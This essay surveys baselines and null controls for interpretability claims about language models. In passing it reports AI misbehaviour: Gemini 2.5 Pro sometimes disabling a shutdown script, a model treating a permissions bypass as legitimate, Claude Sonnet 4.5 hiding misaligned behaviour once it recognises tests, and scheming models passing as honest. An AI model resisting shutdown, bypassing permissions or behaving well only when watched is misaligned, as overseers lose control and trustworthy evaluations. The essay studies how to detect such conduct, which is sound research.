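In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It reports that a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights classified the sentiment of movie reviews better than chance.

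The paper recommends testing findings against null controls, such as shuffled labels, randomly rotated activations, and networks with some or all weights randomized. These controls suit different claims. Rotation is useful for claims about particular neurons, but not for claims based on a linear probe's accuracy, because a probe retrained on the rotated activations would do just as well.

Null controls don't replace text baselines, however. Even if a probe on a trained BERT model clearly beats a probe on the random model, a good text classifier might do just as well.

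*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) starts from a case in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior and a third found that both were partly right. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms, then turn the practices that work into guidelines. Its main examples include running a method on null baselines, testing it on random or complete sets of data instead of hand-picked cases, and following up probes with causal interventions, but they don't include a text-only baseline.

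Other proposals compare a method with what someone could do without access to the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues recommend giving the black-box baseline the same query budget and transcript as the white-box tool. They also want benchmarks to control whether the target model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all.

For activation verbalizers, Li and colleagues call for tests that control for the source of knowledge. One option is to fine-tune the target on invented facts, as in PersonaQA, or to ask about events that the target's training data covers but that are too recent for the verbalizer's. Another is to collect inputs that the two models answer differently, then check whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. A change alone would be weak evidence, since unfamiliar activations could disrupt any answer. The verbalizer should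 switch to the target's answer, and do so more often than with activations from another model.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, include beating standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning in their checklist for useful research. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further and advises researchers to try simple methods before developing new ones. In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without using any white-box tools.

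### A transcript reader in system cards

In its system cards, which describe the tests it ran on new models, Anthropic uses interpretability tools on questions without known answers, such as whether a model recognized a test without saying so. According to *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, most of these case studies don't include a baseline of what can be learned from reading the transcript alone, so it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence the tools added. The post suggests separating what the transcript shows from what only the tools revealed.

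The company could usually do this with little work. Before looking at the tool's output, it could give the transcript to a capable language model, ask it the same question, and print its answer next to the tool's. One of the post's examples is the claim that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". If the language model reading the transcript gave the same answer based on the visible reasoning, the tool's output would support the claim but wouldn't be a new discovery. Even that support would be weaker than it looks if the tool might have recovered the same text from the activations.

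The post adds that researchers often take these readings after the model has acted. A model's representation of a deception it has already carried out may be very different from an intention to deceive. A transcript reader should therefore see only the text up to the point where the tool reads the activations.

### Getting the labels right first

A baseline comparison is informative only if the labels mean what the paper says they mean. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. An apparent example may instead be role-play or a trained reflex, as when a model is fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The prompt may also have changed what the model believes.

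A text search for "Alice" would detect every wrong answer from that model. A probe that matched the search, or even beat it on misspelled names, would reveal little about strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues recommend testing a model in closely related scenarios to see whether its behavior depends on what it believes. They also consider five workarounds, such as detecting statements the model believes are false, regardless of why it makes them, or taking labels from its written reasoning. They judge these valuable but probably insufficient.

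### How many papers report these baselines?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists missing baselines, including comparisons with behavioral methods and with random activations, among the field's persistent problems. Orgad and colleagues likewise write that many papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives. Both are expert judgments, and nobody seems to have counted how many papers omit these baselines.

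The closest thing to a count of how many papers report these baselines is an audit of a different practice. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions that would justify their claims about causes inside a model. None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section on these assumptions. Five supported a causal claim with a good score on some metric without stating the assumptions separately, and three others did so in part.

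A larger audit of 30 papers found no such sections either, but its two coders worked mainly from titles and abstracts. They agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu also chose the ten papers deliberately, so their figures don't estimate how common the problem is across the field.

Counting baselines would require reading full papers, because authors often report them only in a results table or an appendix. It would also require clear rules for what counts. A loose rule would include Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of a probe with prompt length as an input-only baseline, although length was a poor control for their claim.

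### Which control does each claim need?

The table combines these proposals with the problems from earlier sections. The last column gives what a paper can still claim if the baseline does as well as the method.

| Claim | Controls | Remaining claim after a tie |
|---|---|---|
| "The activations encode X" | A strong text classifier and a null control | The activations preserve information about X that is also in the text |
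| "This model knows X" | Another model's activations, and the target's own answers and confidence | X is predictable, but not from anything special to this model's hidden states |
| "This description reads the model's state" | A reader of the full text, a run without activations, and identical text with different weights | The description is plausible, but may come from the text or the verbalizer |
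| "These inputs drove the answer" | A ranking made without the model and the same method on random weights | The method finds parts of the input that would stand out anyway |
| "This tool suggests new hypotheses" | The same number of guesses from a language model | The hypotheses may be correct, but the tool wasn't needed to find them |
| "This tool helps auditors" | The same auditor and budget without the tool | The tool is another way to get the same result |

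For the claim that activations encode something, the text classifier needs all the text that could have affected the activation, including any system prompt.

To test whether a model knows something about itself, researchers should also reverse the roles and predict the other model's behavior from both sets of activations. If the target's activations are better at predicting both models' behavior, the target may just represent text better, as Gemma may have done in the comparison by Ashuach and colleagues. It would be evidence of self-knowledge if each model's activations were better than the other's at predicting its own behavior.

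The strictest of the three controls for a description is to give identical text to models with different weights. The changed model should be one that the verbalizer never trained on.

Researchers can easily forget the control for new hypotheses because a surprising hypothesis feels like a discovery. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading language model could nearly always find an approximately correct explanation for an unexpected behavior within 10 to 100 guesses. They tested only four behaviors, so this is mostly a prediction. If they are right, an interpretability tool is more useful for choosing between explanations than for proposing them.

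### What makes a comparison fair?

An interpretability method and its baseline should get the same amount of tuning. A researcher who tries a probe on 30 layers but gives the text reader one prompt has given the probe 30 chances to do well. The researcher should instead choose both the layer and the prompt on validation data, trying a similar number of each.

Unequal tuning can make a negative result more convincing when it favors the method that fails. Zhong and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder didn't help, even though they tried five versions of their sparse-autoencoder agent, reported the best in their main results, and tried only two black-box agents.

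Labeled data should be equal too. If a probe trains on thousands of examples, one of the text classifiers should train on the same examples.

Whether a baseline should get the same compute as the method depends on the paper's claim. If a verbalizer produces 64 descriptions of a text and the paper claims that they reveal something new, the text reader should also get 64 attempts. But if the paper claims that a probe can serve as a monitor with less compute, the difference in compute is part of the claim, and the paper should report each method's accuracy alongside the compute it uses.

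Both methods also need the same test items and surrounding system. In *Pando*, one language model inferred a rule from the ten decisions and a second applied it, with the same prompts throughout, so only the tool's output differed. Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3 to 50 decisions, and the ranking of methods stayed the same.

A paper should report the baseline alone, the method alone and the two combined, with an interval for the difference. Separate intervals can hide a real gain, for the same reason that unpaired tests can. For *Pando* models that gave no explanations, the agent scored 77.9% (±2.2 points) with gradients and 75.0% (±2.3 points) without them, where the ranges are 90% intervals. These intervals overlap, which might suggest that the 2.9-point gain could be luck.

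Both agents audited the same 240 models, and some rules are harder for every agent, so the two scores are probably correlated across models. If the scores were independent, the interval for the difference would be ±√(2.2² + 2.3²), or about ±3.2 points, and would just include zero. With an assumed correlation of 0.8, the interval would shrink to about ±1.4 points, and the gain would be clear. Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by calculating the difference for each model and then averaging.

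Karvonen and colleagues reported bootstrap intervals for the difference, recalculating it on many random resamples of the test data. The 95% interval included zero at every tool setting they tried. If several test items come from the same conversation, the bootstrap should resample whole conversations, because treating related items as independent makes the interval too narrow.

### From headline to reduced claim

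Imagine a paper titled "A probe reveals that a language model knows when its medical answers are wrong". The model answered 2,000 exam questions in the test set and got 600 wrong. A linear probe on its activations separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. A reviewer asks for the controls in the table, which shows invented results.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.50 |
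| Probe on a random network | 0.62 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier, reading question and answer | 0.78 |
| Probe on another model, reading question and answer | 0.80 |
| Original probe | 0.82 |
| Confidence, text classifier and other model's probe combined | 0.83 |
| The same combination plus the original probe | 0.84 |

The probe easily beats both null controls, so the activations contain information about correctness. Most of that information is also available from the baselines, since the text classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.78 and the three baselines together do slightly better than the probe. Adding the probe to the baselines gives a small but probably real gain of 0.01 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.016).

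The first model's activations predicted its own errors better than the second model's activations did, but this doesn't show that the first model knows when it is wrong. Its activations also predicted the second model's errors better than the second model's own activations did, probably because the first model represents medical questions better. The paper should therefore not use the word "knows".

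The paper also claims that the probe helps doctors find mistakes. Suppose a doctor has time to check 200 answers. The 200 that the combined baselines rank as most suspicious include 150 errors. Adding the probe raises this to 153, but the interval for the difference is −4 to +10, so it isn't clear that adding the probe helps. However, the probe alone finds 147 errors without running a second language model or a text classifier.

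The reduced claim is that a linear probe can flag this model's wrong answers to medical exam questions about as well as three baselines combined, with much less computation. This may be more useful than the headline claim to someone building a monitor.

### Would mandatory baselines do more harm than good?

Many baselines take very little effort, which weakens one objection to reporting them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or randomizing part of a network requires no retraining of the target model. With B randomized versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B+1), so 20 versions are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible. Running an agent without its tool takes less computation than running it with the tool.

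Producing test questions with reliable answers can cost more than running the baseline. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $3,300 on model calls for each evaluation run of CHIVE, but they released the data, so others can reuse it.

The objection is stronger for trained readers. A fair comparison with an activation oracle may require training a text-only model on a million examples, which a small group may be unable to afford. Such a group could compare its method with a prompted reader and claim an advantage only over that reader.

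A strict rule could also suppress early methods that do worse than baselines at first but might improve. Several proposals allow for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, and Orgad and colleagues consider such work essential to progress. Google DeepMind considers baselines crucial for papers that recommend a method but less important for papers that aim to explain a phenomenon, which it says should instead test the explanation's predictions.

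These are good reasons to publish a promising method that loses to a baseline, but not to leave the baseline out. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress largely by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. The team now thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing them on tasks.

A checklist can also give a false sense of rigor, as Lan and colleagues warn. An author could satisfy a rule that requires "a text baseline" by reporting prompt length. This would be harder if authors had to explain which alternative explanation each baseline rules out.

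A more serious objection is that behavior may mislead in the cases that matter most. Google DeepMind describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. An output-only baseline on the unmodified model would not have revealed this behavior. Smith and colleagues likewise expect that a sufficiently capable scheming model would be extremely hard to tell from an honest one by its behavior.

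In such cases, matching the model's ordinary behavior is the wrong standard, but other controls still apply. Changing activations can itself cause strange behavior, so researchers should check that equally large changes in unrelated directions don't have the same effect. A transcript reader is also worth running, because a model that hides something from its users may reveal it in its reasoning. Google DeepMind recommends trying simple methods even on problems that researchers chose because they expected only interpretability to work.

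A tie between a tool and a baseline on an easy benchmark is weak evidence about a hard one, especially when the baseline is already close to the best possible score. A win on an easy benchmark is equally limited evidence. A better test would use questions that a text reader usually gets wrong but that researchers can check by experiment. They should select these questions with one reader and test with another, so that the test isn't just a collection of questions the first reader missed by chance. CHIVE comes fairly close to this, since text readers left plenty of room for improvement, and the tools still didn't help. Until tools do help on such tests, CHIVE advises treating causal claims based on the tools' output as suggestive evidence only.
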